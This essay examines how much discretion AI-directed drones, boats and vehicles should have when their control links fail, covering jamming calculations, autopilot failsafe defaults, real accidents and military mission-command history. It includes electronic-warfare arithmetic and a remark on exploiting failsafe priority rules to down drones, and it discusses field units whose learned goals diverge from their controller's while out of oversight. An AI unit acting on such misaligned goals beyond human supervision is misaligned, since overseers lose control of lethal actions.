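# How much autonomy AI-directed machines need at the edge when links fail

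## Central controllers, field units and broken links

An AI system can direct drones, ground vehicles or boats remotely, giving each a task and correcting it as reports come back. It does this over a communication link, usually radio and sometimes relayed by satellite. When the link fails, each machine has only its last orders, its sensors and its onboard software. Engineers have more recently had to decide how much freedom a machine should then have, a problem armies have long faced because they have always sent people out of reach of their commanders.

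The central controller is the AI system, together with the people who oversee it, that assigns tasks to machines and normally supervises them over the link. A field unit is a machine, or a small group of machines, that carries out those tasks elsewhere. That location is called the edge. Software also runs at the edge when it runs on the machine itself rather than in a data centre. A link is lost when a unit can no longer exchange messages with its controller. Discretion is the range of choices a unit may make without asking. A drone that may decide which area to search first, or when to give up, has much more discretion than one that may only pick its own route to a fixed point.

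The most widely used distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has since ordered the Pentagon to update. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A missile that steers itself onto a ship chosen by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its seeker. The directive also describes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which let a person step in and stop an attack. If that person is at a distance, they can't do so once the link fails.

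A weapon's hardware alone does not determine which category it falls into. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, although the company says an operator still makes the final call. The article also shows how the category can become unclear after launch, even though the drones have not changed. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether hunting them down one at a time still counts as attacking the group a human selected.

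### How links fail

Jamming is the cause that an opponent controls most directly. A jammer transmits on the frequency that a receiver is using and drowns out the wanted signal. Engineers measure the effect with the jamming-to-signal ratio, written J/S: the power of the jamming divided by the power of the wanted signal, both taken at the receiver. (In decibels, as JED (2022), an electronic-warfare trade journal, explains, the division becomes a subtraction.) Received power falls with the square of distance. *Objective 3.10*, an engineering course text on electromagnetic warfare, combines the jammer's path and the operator's path into one formula for signal over jamming, which turned upside down gives

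J/S = (P_J × G_J × R_T²) / (P_T × G_T × R_J²)

Here P_J and P_T are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, G_J and G_T are their antenna gains (how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver), and R_J and R_T are their distances from the drone. If the powers and gains are equal, J/S depends only on the distances. With a jammer 1 km from the drone and an operator 10 km away, J/S is (10/1)², or 100 to 1, so the operator would need 100 times the power to match the jammer from that distance.

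The jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) a link can tolerate depends on the radio. The receiver in the course text's worked example needs a signal at least 0.06 times as strong as the jamming, so it tolerates a J/S of up to about 17. A jammer 75 km away, with a stronger transmitter and a better antenna than the sender, reaches only about 15, and the message gets through. At 50 km the ratio rises to about 34 and the link fails. If the same receiver were on a drone flying from its operator straight towards a jammer 11 km away, and the operator and jammer had equal power and antennas, the link would break about 8.8 km out, 2.2 km short of the jammer. Jamming is worst near whatever the jammer protects, which is usually where the controller has sent the drone.

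Jamming can also cut a two-way link in only one direction, because it acts on receivers and the link has one at each end. When the drone in the earlier case is 10 km out, the operator's receiver is 11 km from the jammer, and the J/S there is only about 0.8 if the drone transmits at the same power as the other transmitters. The drone's video may keep arriving after the operator's commands have stopped getting through, so the operator could see a mistake but not stop it. JED ranks this as the jammer's next-best result after cutting both directions.

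Radio designers use two techniques to resist jamming. A frequency-hopping radio changes channel on a schedule that sender and receiver share; SINCGARS, a standard US combat radio, does so more than 100 times a second. Spread-spectrum radios spread the signal over a wide band, which forces the jammer to spread its power as well. Both techniques, as *Objective 3.10* describes them, make jamming harder, but they also require the sender and receiver to stay synchronized, and neither removes the advantage of a transmitter closer to the receiver.

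Terrain can break a link even without an opponent. The radios work more or less along a line of sight, so hills and the curve of the Earth block them. The course text gives a rule of thumb for flat ground, with heights in feet and range in miles: R = √(2h₁) + √(2h₂). An antenna 10 feet up can reach a drone at 200 feet over about 24 miles (39 km). If the drone drops to 50 feet, the range shrinks to about 14 miles (23 km), and a ridge can shorten it to almost nothing. Pilots fly low and behind hills to hide from radar, but a drone that does the same may lose its link.

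A satellite link works beyond the horizon but depends on somebody else's network. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen unmanned US Navy boats drifting off California and stopped a test for almost an hour, according to Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. All the boats lost contact at once because they relied on the same service.

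Links can also fail when they are overloaded. Reuters reported that Starlink struggled to hold a solid connection during Navy tests in April 2025 because controlling several boats and drones at once took so much data. In a safety report, the Navy blamed reliance on Starlink "under multiple-vehicle load" and also faulted equipment from two other suppliers. This makes it harder to direct large groups of machines centrally, since demand on the link grows with the size of the group.

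Delay causes a milder form of the same problem. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 km overhead, and down again. A drone's video and the controller's correction each make that trip, so the correction arrives at least half a second after the event that prompted it. That hardly matters for choosing which valley to search, but a drone diving at 30 metres a second covers 15 metres in that time.

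Finally, a unit may stay silent deliberately, because transmitting can reveal its position to an enemy and some missiles home on the transmission itself. *Objective 3.10* recounts that in the first Gulf War some American aircrews broadcast "Magnum", the well-known code word for launching such missiles, and Iraqi radar operators would usually switch off although no missile was coming. A drone that keeps radio silence for the same reason may still be able to receive new orders, but its controller can't tell whether they suit the drone's situation, which is the reverse of the jamming case above.

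### What a broken link separates

While a link works, the field unit reports facts to the controller, and the controller sends back decisions. The controller has the wider picture, which includes reports from other units, intelligence, the purpose of the operation and recent changes in what its leaders want. It also has the authority to approve serious actions. The field unit has current local facts, such as what is on the road in front of it. Good decisions generally need what both sides have, and a broken link stops them from sharing it. Granting the unit discretion beforehand gives it some of the controller's authority, but it still lacks the wider picture.

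In a hypothetical case, a controller sends four small armed drones to find mobile missile launchers in three named areas: a quarry, a stretch of forest and the fields beside a village. Civilians may be present in any of them. While the link holds, a person must approve every strike. Twelve minutes after take-off, all four drones lose contact.

Suppose one drone's camera detects a launcher at minute 14, on a track 600 metres outside the forest area, with several people beside it. At minute 16 the controller receives a report from another source that villagers are leaving their homes along the same track. The drone has the launcher's position but no permission to leave its area or fire, and it has only its camera to distinguish villagers from a launch crew. The controller could settle both matters in seconds, but it has no report of the launcher.

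If the drone is allowed to do nothing outside its orders, it turns back to the trees, and the launcher drives off and perhaps fires. But if it is allowed to pursue and attack any launcher it finds, it might kill a family on the road. Intermediate options include following the launcher at a distance or sending one drone back to within radio range, but each uses more fuel, reduces coverage of the other areas or increases the risk of being shot down. The drones' software also cannot work out how long the silence will last. The jamming might lift at minute 17 or not at all, and the controller may meanwhile have called off the search.

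### Why the problem has become urgent

In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* says their autonomy is improving but still needs significant pilot involvement. Losing the link to the pilot can therefore still have serious consequences.

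In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report published by the Atlantic Council in August, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to presume that most of its future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or nonexistent. The reasons include jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons. Daniels sees AI as part of the remedy, for example in systems that keep track of a target after losing contact with their operator. But he worries that the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing and training that would let people rely on it, and he recommends settling who holds authority over an AI system at each stage of its life. Firms that sell military AI, including Primer AI and Latent AI, helped to fund the work, which is a reason for some caution about how much AI can help. The funding gives little reason to doubt the report's assessment of the links,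 which the Navy's own tests support.

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is still mostly a plan. A memo of 30 November calls for a nominee as commander by 7 January 2027 and an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this rank needs legislation, although according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The start-up money is to come from a bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). The approved mission statement concerns building and sustaining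 affordable unmanned systems at scale, and its quoted wording does not cover what those systems may do when their links fail.

### Whose goals have to be right

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its principals want, including in situations they did not foresee. Its principals are the people, or the controller, it acts for. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth as saying in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His statement treats alignment as one quantity that a military might have more or less of, but when links can fail, it makes sense to distinguish at least two quantities.

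One question is whether the central controller has the right goals. If it does not, field units that follow its orders will carry out its mistakes. The other is whether each field unit has the right goals, which a sound controller does not guarantee. The unit typically runs a smaller model than the controller because it has less power and computing hardware. Its developers may have trained that model separately, on different examples. The unit also works from an order that compresses the controller's goals into a message short enough to send. The controller in the example may have the goal of finding launchers without harming villagers, while the software on one drone has in effect learned to chase any long vehicle under netting.

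While the link works, a supervisor who is watching may notice such a difference and correct it. The same NPR story reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. When the link drops, even a well-staffed monitoring team loses its view of the unit, which will act on whatever goals its software actually has until contact returns.

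## What a machine does by default when its link drops

The simplest way to deal with a lost link is to choose the machine's response before it leaves, often from a menu in the autopilot's settings. Engineers call this a failsafe or lost-link procedure. If messages stop for a set number of seconds, the machine flies home, holds position or lands, depending on which action was chosen. It makes no judgement about its mission.

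### Timers

An autopilot can detect a broken link only from the absence of expected messages. The ground station sends a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and each one restarts a timer on the machine. If the timer runs out, the software treats the link as lost. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists several events that stop the heartbeat: the operator may have turned off the ground station, the drone may have flown out of range, or a radio may have lost power. The autopilot can't distinguish these events from jamming, so it responds to all of them in the same way.

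A second open-source autopilot, PX4, runs two timers in succession. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* advises operators to keep the first one short, because the drone keeps following the last command from the operator's sticks until it expires. During the second timer, the drone holds position and waits for the operator to reconnect. A long wait suits long flights, on which the link often drops for a moment. A wait of zero makes the drone abandon its task at the first interruption. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a similar pair of timers for fixed-wing aircraft, with a separate action for each.

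The operator and the drone can also use the waiting period to try to restore contact. The operator can switch to another ground station or frequency, and the drone can climb to regain its line of sight, although climbing exposes it to radar.

A timer on incoming messages doesn't detect a failure of the drone's outgoing link. If jamming blocks only the drone's reports, the operator's heartbeat signal still arrives and the failsafe procedure never starts, even though the operator can no longer see what the drone is doing. The operator can then trigger the procedure by turning off the transmitter, which ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* lists as one of the triggers.

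### Return, hold, land, continue or shut down

Returning is a common choice for aircraft, and it tends to restore the link. In the earlier case of a drone flying straight towards a jammer, retreating about 800 metres from the point where the link broke cuts the jamming-to-signal ratio from about 17 to about 7, which gives the radio a comfortable margin.

To return home after losing its link, a drone must know its own position and that of home, and have enough fuel for a route that clears the terrain. Most drones get their position from satellite navigation signals, which are very weak near the ground, so an opponent who jams the control link can often jam navigation too. The drone must then estimate its position from motion sensors, whose errors build up, or match camera images against a map. If home is a ship or a truck, it may also have moved. A drone that flies straight back to its operator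 reveals the operator's location to anyone watching. A return point some distance away reduces that danger, but someone then has to fetch the drone.

Holding position works well for short outages. A multicopter hovers, a fixed-wing aircraft circles and a ground vehicle stops. To hover in one place, a drone also needs a position fix, or the wind will carry it away. An aircraft that holds position stays inside the jamming and is an easy target. If the link stays down, it will need another default before its battery or fuel runs out.

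Landing requires the least navigation, since the drone needs only its height and a suitable place to land directly below. The autopilot often has no information about what is below, which may be a lake, a busy road, or enemy soldiers who could capture the drone's radio and recordings.

A machine that continues its plan when the link drops can still finish its work. Both autopilots can ignore a lost link during a preprogrammed mission. This suits a mapping flight over farmland, where the operator has little to add after take-off. It is less suitable where circumstances change quickly, because the operator can't cancel a plan that has gone wrong, and the drone will carry it out to the end unless the order expires.

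The last option is for the machine to disable itself. In February 2009 an electrical failure cut all communications with an MQ-1 Predator, a US Air Force drone, near Balad in Iraq. According to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009), the aircraft began a preprogrammed termination routine that shut down its engine, and the $4.5 million drone crashed without injuring anyone. By contrast, another Predator, whose crew lost contact about eight and a half hours into a mission, flew on uncontrolled until its fuel ran out some 12 hours later, the US Air Force reported. Termination keeps a runaway aircraft from reaching a city or a border, but it is safe only over empty ground, and it destroys a machine whose link might have come back a minute later.

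When several faults occur at once, the software needs a rule for choosing between defaults. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafe)* gives priority to the more severe action, so if one fault calls for a return and another for a landing, the vehicle lands. This rule is sensible when equipment breaks by chance, but an attacker who jams both control and navigation can use it to bring drones down where it suits them.

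### When the procedure itself fails

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing more than a tonne, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its default was to return to base, but FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it veered northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. It had gone 23 miles (37 km) by the time its operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed it. A rear admiral blamed a flaw in the software's logic. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on *Aviation Week*, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and it abandoned the routine and flew on.

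If that account is right, the software could handle a command or a lost link separately, but failed when the two came almost together. Links often fade in and out before they fail, so this combination is not unusual. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights and modified the software. It also planned to move the flights to Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). FlightGlobal reported that the helicopter flew again on 10 October.

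A more serious failure came a year earlier, on 13 September 2009, when an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a larger relative of the Predator, lost its satellite link over Afghanistan and flew towards Tajikistan. The Register says unmanned aircraft normally circle until contact returns, but this one did not follow its safety protocols. After its pilot tried repeatedly to regain control, commanders sent an F-15E fighter, which destroyed the Reaper's engine with a missile. Drawing on leaked military reports, Chivers, Gall and colleagues write in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan* that the satellite link then suddenly came back, too late to save the aircraft, and controllers steered it into a remote mountainside.

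The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* promised that a board would investigate. Drone Wars' crash list cites official investigations for many other losses but only a press report for this one, so the cause, and any change that followed, may never have become public. The Air Force did have a backstop outside the drone, with a fighter within reach and a few minutes to spare, which is far more than a controller can count on with dozens of cheap drones behind enemy lines.

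Even when a default works, the machine can crash after the link returns. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the loss of another MQ-9, at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023. The aircraft touched down normally and the pilot pulled the throttle back to idle. Three seconds later the link from the ground station failed. The default for a link lost at high speed on the runway is to take off again, so the aircraft went to full power and lifted off. Six seconds after lift-off the link came back and control passed automatically to the pilot's station. The throttle lever there was still at idle, so the engine dropped to idle and the aircraft stalled. It hit the runway 15 seconds after the link returned. The loss came to $21.5 million.

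The investigators attributed the crash to the lost link and to the crew, who should have moved the throttle to match the aircraft's settings or switched off the ground transmitter. After losing the link, the crew had 15 seconds to do either before it returned. A different rule for handing back control would have made the lapse less dangerous. For example, ArduPilot's software for ground vehicles keeps the default behavior running after the radio signal returns, until the operator uses a switch to retake control.

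### Where stopping is safe

Spacecraft are the best case for a simple default. When a probe's software detects a serious fault, the probe enters safe mode, in which it shuts down nonessential equipment, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, and waits for instructions from Earth. Many probes also have a command-loss timer, often set to days, which starts a recovery procedure if no command arrives before it runs out. Waiting does little harm because a probe coasting between planets doesn't obstruct anyone, and it can wait for weeks as long as it has sunlight.

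Even in space, stopping to wait for instructions is sometimes the wrong default. NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, but engineers had the probe back at work within three days. If it had paused for that long on the day of the flyby, it would have missed most of the observations it had travelled nine years to make. Engineers had therefore programmed it to recover from faults by itself and continue observing during the days around the encounter.

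At sea, stopping is often tolerable too. The Starlink outage described earlier apparently only interrupted a test. But in another 2025 test off California, a drone boat stalled and a second one hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Weeks before, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. StratNews Global, also drawing on Reuters, attributes both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

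Neither accident clearly shows a lost-link procedure at work, and the reports do not describe either boat's default. The collision is still relevant because a stalled boat behaves just like one holding position. It is safe only if other boats can detect it and steer around it, so the safety of one machine's default depends on its neighbours' software. The changes Asia Times mentions, suspended contracts and turmoil in the programme's leadership, are not technical fixes.

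On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out of action. By default, Waymo's driverless taxis treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes also request remote confirmation before proceeding. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

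Here the link had not necessarily failed, but for a car waiting at a junction a late answer has much the same effect as none. Waymo did not give figures, but suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. They keep up when 9 arrive each minute, but when 12 arrive the queue grows by two cars a minute. After an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 12 minutes for an answer. The waiting cars also add to the congestion. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free particular cars first.

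Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but it has an interest in that number and doesn't report alongside it how many cars got stuck. Afterwards it changed the software across the fleet, giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution, and it responded to their failure by relying more on the car. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures.

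Whether a default is safe depends on where the machine is. Stopping is harmless in deep space, usually harmless on open water and hazardous at a road junction. The number of machines also matters, because an outage that affects a whole fleet triggers the same default in every machine at once. Other drivers can go around one stopped taxi, but a hundred stopped taxis may block an ambulance.

### The four drones under each default

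The four small armed drones sent to find missile launchers lost contact at minute 12. This example assumes that their timers add up to 30 seconds and that they fly at 20 metres a second. If the default is to return, the drone over the forest is 1.8 km closer to home by minute 14, when the launcher appears on the track, and its camera probably never picks it up. The drones harm no villagers, but the launcher escapes, and four drones converging on their launch point may reveal the people there.

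A drone that holds position over the forest might well see the launcher, 600 metres outside its area. If the jamming lifts at minute 17, the controller gets a three-minute-old sighting to consider alongside the report of villagers on the same track, and a person can decide what to do. This is the best result any of the defaults offers, but it depends on the jamming ending soon. If the jamming continues, the drone circles until a low battery forces it to do something else.

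Landing would put one drone into the trees and another, carrying explosives, into fields where villagers might find it. Shutting down in the air would be worse beside the village, although it might be acceptable over the quarry if the quarry is empty. Shutting down would also mean losing all four machines and whatever they had recorded.

If the drones continue the search, they cover their areas, record what they find and bring the pictures home. They are still not allowed to fire, because firing needs a person's approval, which they cannot receive without the link. The sighting of the launcher arrives late, perhaps too late to be useful. Meanwhile, the controller may have called off the search, for example because friendly troops are moving into the forest, and the drones cannot receive that order.

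The best fixed procedure for this mission probably combines several of these. The drones could lock their weapons when the link drops, keep searching for ten minutes, and then fly to a collection point well away from the launch team. This three-step procedure is still a default action because the people who planned the flight made every choice in it.

### The case for delegating nothing more

There is a good argument for having the machine simply wait. The Register notes that broken links are routine and seldom have serious consequences, because operators almost always regain control soon afterwards. A *Washington Post* investigation, republished in UAS Vision's *194 US Military UAS Class A Accidents Since 2001*, found disrupted or lost links in more than a quarter of the worst US military drone crashes. The two findings are compatible, since a count of crashes leaves out the times a drone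 circled for a few minutes and then carried on. If most outages are short, a machine that waits loses little and avoids making a serious decision just before a better-informed person reconnects.

Mistakes also differ in how easily people can undo them. A controller can relaunch a drone that came home too early, but nobody can reverse a strike on a family. Letting a machine decide whether to use force therefore has to produce large benefits to justify even a small rate of error, and the size of the benefits required can be calculated.

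A fixed procedure also makes the machine predictable while nobody can observe it. Air traffic controllers can clear the route home, and a commander can warn troops which way the drones will come. Engineers can test a fixed procedure much more thoroughly than open-ended judgement, since it has only a few states and a limited number of transitions between them. The Fire Scout case can be used against this argument, but it can also support it. If professional engineers missed a fault in a rule as simple as "go home", they would surely miss more in software that weighs up targets, civilians and the purpose of an operation. When a fixed rule goes wrong, investigators can usually find the line of code or the setting responsible, and the person who approved it.

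A drone that flies home when its link drops has no learned goal to pursue in the wrong way. Its designers may have chosen a bad rule, but they can read it before take-off, whereas nobody can yet reliably read a trained model's goals.

The argument is weak because it treats the loss of a link as bad luck, when an opponent can cause it deliberately. If every drone turns back when its link fails, a jammer that costs less than the drones can protect a missile launcher every day without shooting any of them down. The outage then lasts as long as the opponent wants, so the reassuring record of short outages no longer applies. If the drones instead continue the search with weapons locked, jamming no longer ends the mission, but it still prevents any attack that needs a person's approval.

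In crowded surroundings, a machine may need some judgement just to stop safely. A car has to find a place to pull over, and a drone has to recognise that the field below is full of people. This is a reason to let machines make their own decisions about movement, as Waymo did after the power cut. It is a much weaker reason to let them choose what to attack, and the case for a fixed default remains strong for those decisions.

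## How armies direct units they cannot reach

The US Army, like many others, expects an infantry officer who loses radio contact to keep working towards the purpose of the operation and to change the plan if necessary. The American services call this mission command. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to them, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan fails or orders stop arriving.

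### How mission command works

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) gives almost the same list. A unit needs competence, trust and shared understanding before it leaves. It takes the commander's intent and the mission order with it, and once it is out of contact it has to use its initiative and accept some risk.

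Commander's intent is a short statement of why the operation is happening and what the situation should look like at the end. The Army wants soldiers two levels down to be able to remember it, and considers anything longer than a brief paragraph probably too long. The Air Force advises commanders to leave out whatever subordinates can work out for themselves. A mission order then gives each unit a task, the reason for it, and the few details that several units must share, such as timings, but does not prescribe how to do the task.

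Suppose the controller in the launcher example had sent four teams of human scouts instead of four drones, with the intent of stopping the launchers from firing without harming the villagers. The forest team loses radio contact, then spots the launcher on the track outside its area. Disciplined initiative means soldiers follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer fit. If there is time, they try to reach their commander. If they can't, they consider whether a change of plan would serve the intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting other units, which might be about to shell that track. Then they act, and report when they can. These scouts would probably follow the launcher at a distance and hold their fire.

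The US Army requires subordinates to depart from orders that no longer make sense if they can't reach their commander. Those who are unsure whether to call first or act should act, as long as the action fits the commander's intent. Officers will take that risk only if they expect support afterwards, so commanders have to tolerate some honest mistakes. Commanders remain responsible for the results even when they delegate authority.

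Before the link fails, a commander can check whether a subordinate has understood an order. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant asked William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston and damage the South's resources for war. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman sent one, and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. Grant could tell from this reply that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted into the wider Union strategy, which he could not have learned from an acknowledgement alone.

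An intent can be very short if the people receiving it already know a lot. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the crews of seven US Air Force helicopters on the east coast worked for a week on the spoken order "go help Americans". They flew medical and rescue teams to the World Trade Center and the Pentagon without asking for more guidance. The crews already knew what kind of help a rescue helicopter can give, which civilian agency to work with and what risks their superiors would accept, so the order did not need to include these details.

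A better test of isolation came in July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut telephone lines and blocked roads, and some German reports overestimated their numbers tenfold. The Army's account draws on a popular military website and appears in a manual meant to promote initiative, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence that it works.

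Intent can also go out of date. The US Air Force considers mission-type orders most effective when the assumptions behind the intent are likely to hold until the job is done. Scouts who follow the old intent perfectly may still get in the way if their commander has since called off the search.

### From Prussia to the Pacific

Mission command descends from a Prussian practice later called *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806 discredited the old army leadership, and armies had also grown too large for one man to direct from a hilltop. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only essential orders, and thought a general who kept intervening would do his subordinates' work badly and neglect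 his own. German regulations adopted these ideas in 1888.

Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, distinguishes three degrees of initiative in the German tradition. The scout examples here are hypothetical.

| What the subordinate changes | When this is acceptable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Always, within the limits of the mission | The team chooses its own route through the forest |
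| The mission, while keeping to the intent | The situation has changed fundamentally, and there is no time or no way to ask | The team leaves the forest to follow the launcher |
| The intent itself | An extraordinary opportunity arises, or going on would cause losses out of proportion to the gain, and there is no time or no way to ask | The team abandons the search after finding the enemy's headquarters |

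An officer decides whether the situation has changed fundamentally by asking whether the commander would have given the same mission had he known how things would develop. German doctrine leaves it to professional judgement when an officer may depart from the intent itself. Sonnenberger, a German officer, writes that history suggests superiors often judge a departure from orders only by whether it succeeded, which gives the next officer little guidance.

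Air forces keep some decisions at the top because aircraft can reach any part of a theatre, and a commander who divides them permanently among many ground units can't concentrate them where they are needed most. The US Air Force therefore combines centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. One commander sets priorities for the whole air effort. Regional headquarters receive authority to plan and coordinate their own operations, and crews make the tactical decisions.

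Its historical model is General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the Southwest Pacific during the Second World War. Distances were huge and communications poor. Kenney set up air task forces, each usually built around a bomber wing with its own planning staff, and assigned them units, missions and areas. He sent general orders from time to time and gave detailed instructions only for special missions. When a task force lost touch with headquarters, it still had the authority and staff to run a campaign.

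That middle layer is easy to overlook in a comparison with drones. The Air Force passes control only to levels that have the staff, expertise, resources and communications to plan and coordinate operations. By that standard, a small drone might qualify to execute a task but would hardly qualify to control an operation.

### Waiting for a signal at Jutland

On 31 May 1916 Vice-Admiral David Beatty led six British battlecruisers, fast ships with heavy guns and relatively thin armour, across the North Sea. The four powerful battleships of Rear-Admiral Hugh Evan-Thomas's 5th Battle Squadron sailed about five miles from Beatty's flagship, *Lion*, and had joined him only eight days before the fleet left port.

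At 2.32 pm, after his scouts reported German ships, Beatty turned south-southeast to meet them. *Lion* signalled the turn with flags, which Evan-Thomas's flagship *Barham* could not read at that distance through the smoke. *Lion* had previously sent *Barham* course changes by searchlight, so Evan-Thomas expected a searchlight message if Beatty wanted him to turn. None came, and he continued roughly north for about eight minutes.

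Yates (1998), in *The Jutland controversy*, estimates that the gap grew to almost 10 miles, while Wavell Room's *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland* gives almost 15. The lower figure is more plausible, because two forces steaming directly apart, each at the 22 knots Beatty had signalled, would add just under six nautical miles in eight minutes. Beatty began the fight without his four strongest ships, and two of his battlecruisers blew up, killing more than 2,000 men. Careless storage of propellant probably explains the explosions, but the four missing battleships would have drawn some of the German fire and returned a good deal of their own.

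Historians disagree about who was to blame. Wavell Room criticises Beatty but also faults Evan-Thomas for failing to watch the flagship and ignoring his own captain's advice to turn. Yates mostly blames *Lion*, which never sent the searchlight message, and notes that Beatty privately admitted in 1916 that he could not get a signal through. Yates also doubts the story about the captain's advice, because it seems to rest on the captain's own word during the disputes of the 1920s. He is not neutral, since he sets out to show that Beatty concealed his failings, but his account is more convincing because he tests letters and signal records against each other.

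The two forces also worked under different rules. Evan-Thomas came from the main fleet, where detailed orders left captains little freedom and ships normally manoeuvred on a signal. According to *Signaling*, a page on a website about the battle, Beatty disliked this dependence on signals and taught his captains to follow the flagship's movements. But Evan-Thomas had never received the battlecruisers' standing orders, and Beatty apparently did not meet him in the days before they sailed. Beatty later wrote that, had they trained together, Evan-Thomas "would have done the right thing instinctively without orders". That was a fair point, but Beatty had been responsible for arranging at least a conversation.

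Evan-Thomas supposed that the silence was deliberate, and that Beatty was leaving him on the northern course and would soon send him a new one to cut off the enemy. An autopilot expects a regular heartbeat message and treats its absence as a fault, but the 5th Battle Squadron had no such message, so its admiral could not tell whether a signal had failed or Beatty had chosen not to send one.

Something similar happened about two hours later. Beatty had met the main German fleet and turned north, and the 5th Battle Squadron passed him going the other way. It kept heading towards the German battleships until a late order to turn arrived, and it came under heavy fire as it turned. Yates again holds Beatty responsible for the signalling. It is harder to defend Evan-Thomas for waiting this time, because he could see the enemy himself.

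Admiral George Tryon had tried to prepare the Royal Navy's captains for such moments by drilling the Mediterranean Fleet to follow its leader with few signals. The navy largely abandoned his efforts to encourage initiative after he died in a collision between two of his battleships in 1893. The Strategist's *Beating away from the lee shore of Jutland (part 1)* describes the absence of initiative as the navy's greatest regret about Jutland. According to The Strategist's *Beating away from the lee shore of Jutland (part 2)*, the navy had learned most of the lessons by 1939. It gives the example of Commodore Henry Harwood, whose three cruisers fought the German warship *Graf Spee* off the River Plate.

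### Steinmetz and the wrong kind of initiative

At the start of the Franco-Prussian War, Moltke planned to cross the river Saar on a wide front on 9 August 1870, pin the French army in place and send troops round its flanks. General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, who had plenty of initiative, commanded the First Army, one of three German armies on the frontier. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history website, he deliberately disobeyed Moltke's directives and sent his men south onto roads reserved for the Second Army because he wanted the glory of attacking first.

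On 6 August one of his divisions found French troops on the heights near Spicheren. The division's commander took them for a rearguard covering a retreat and attacked on his own judgement, but the French force was much larger than that. Other Prussian units marched towards the sound of the guns without waiting for orders, and the French withdrew that night, although the Prussians had lost more men. The victory came three days early and in the wrong place for Moltke's plan to envelop the French. Welsh, writing for the Warfare History Network, says the plan had been frustrated at the border.

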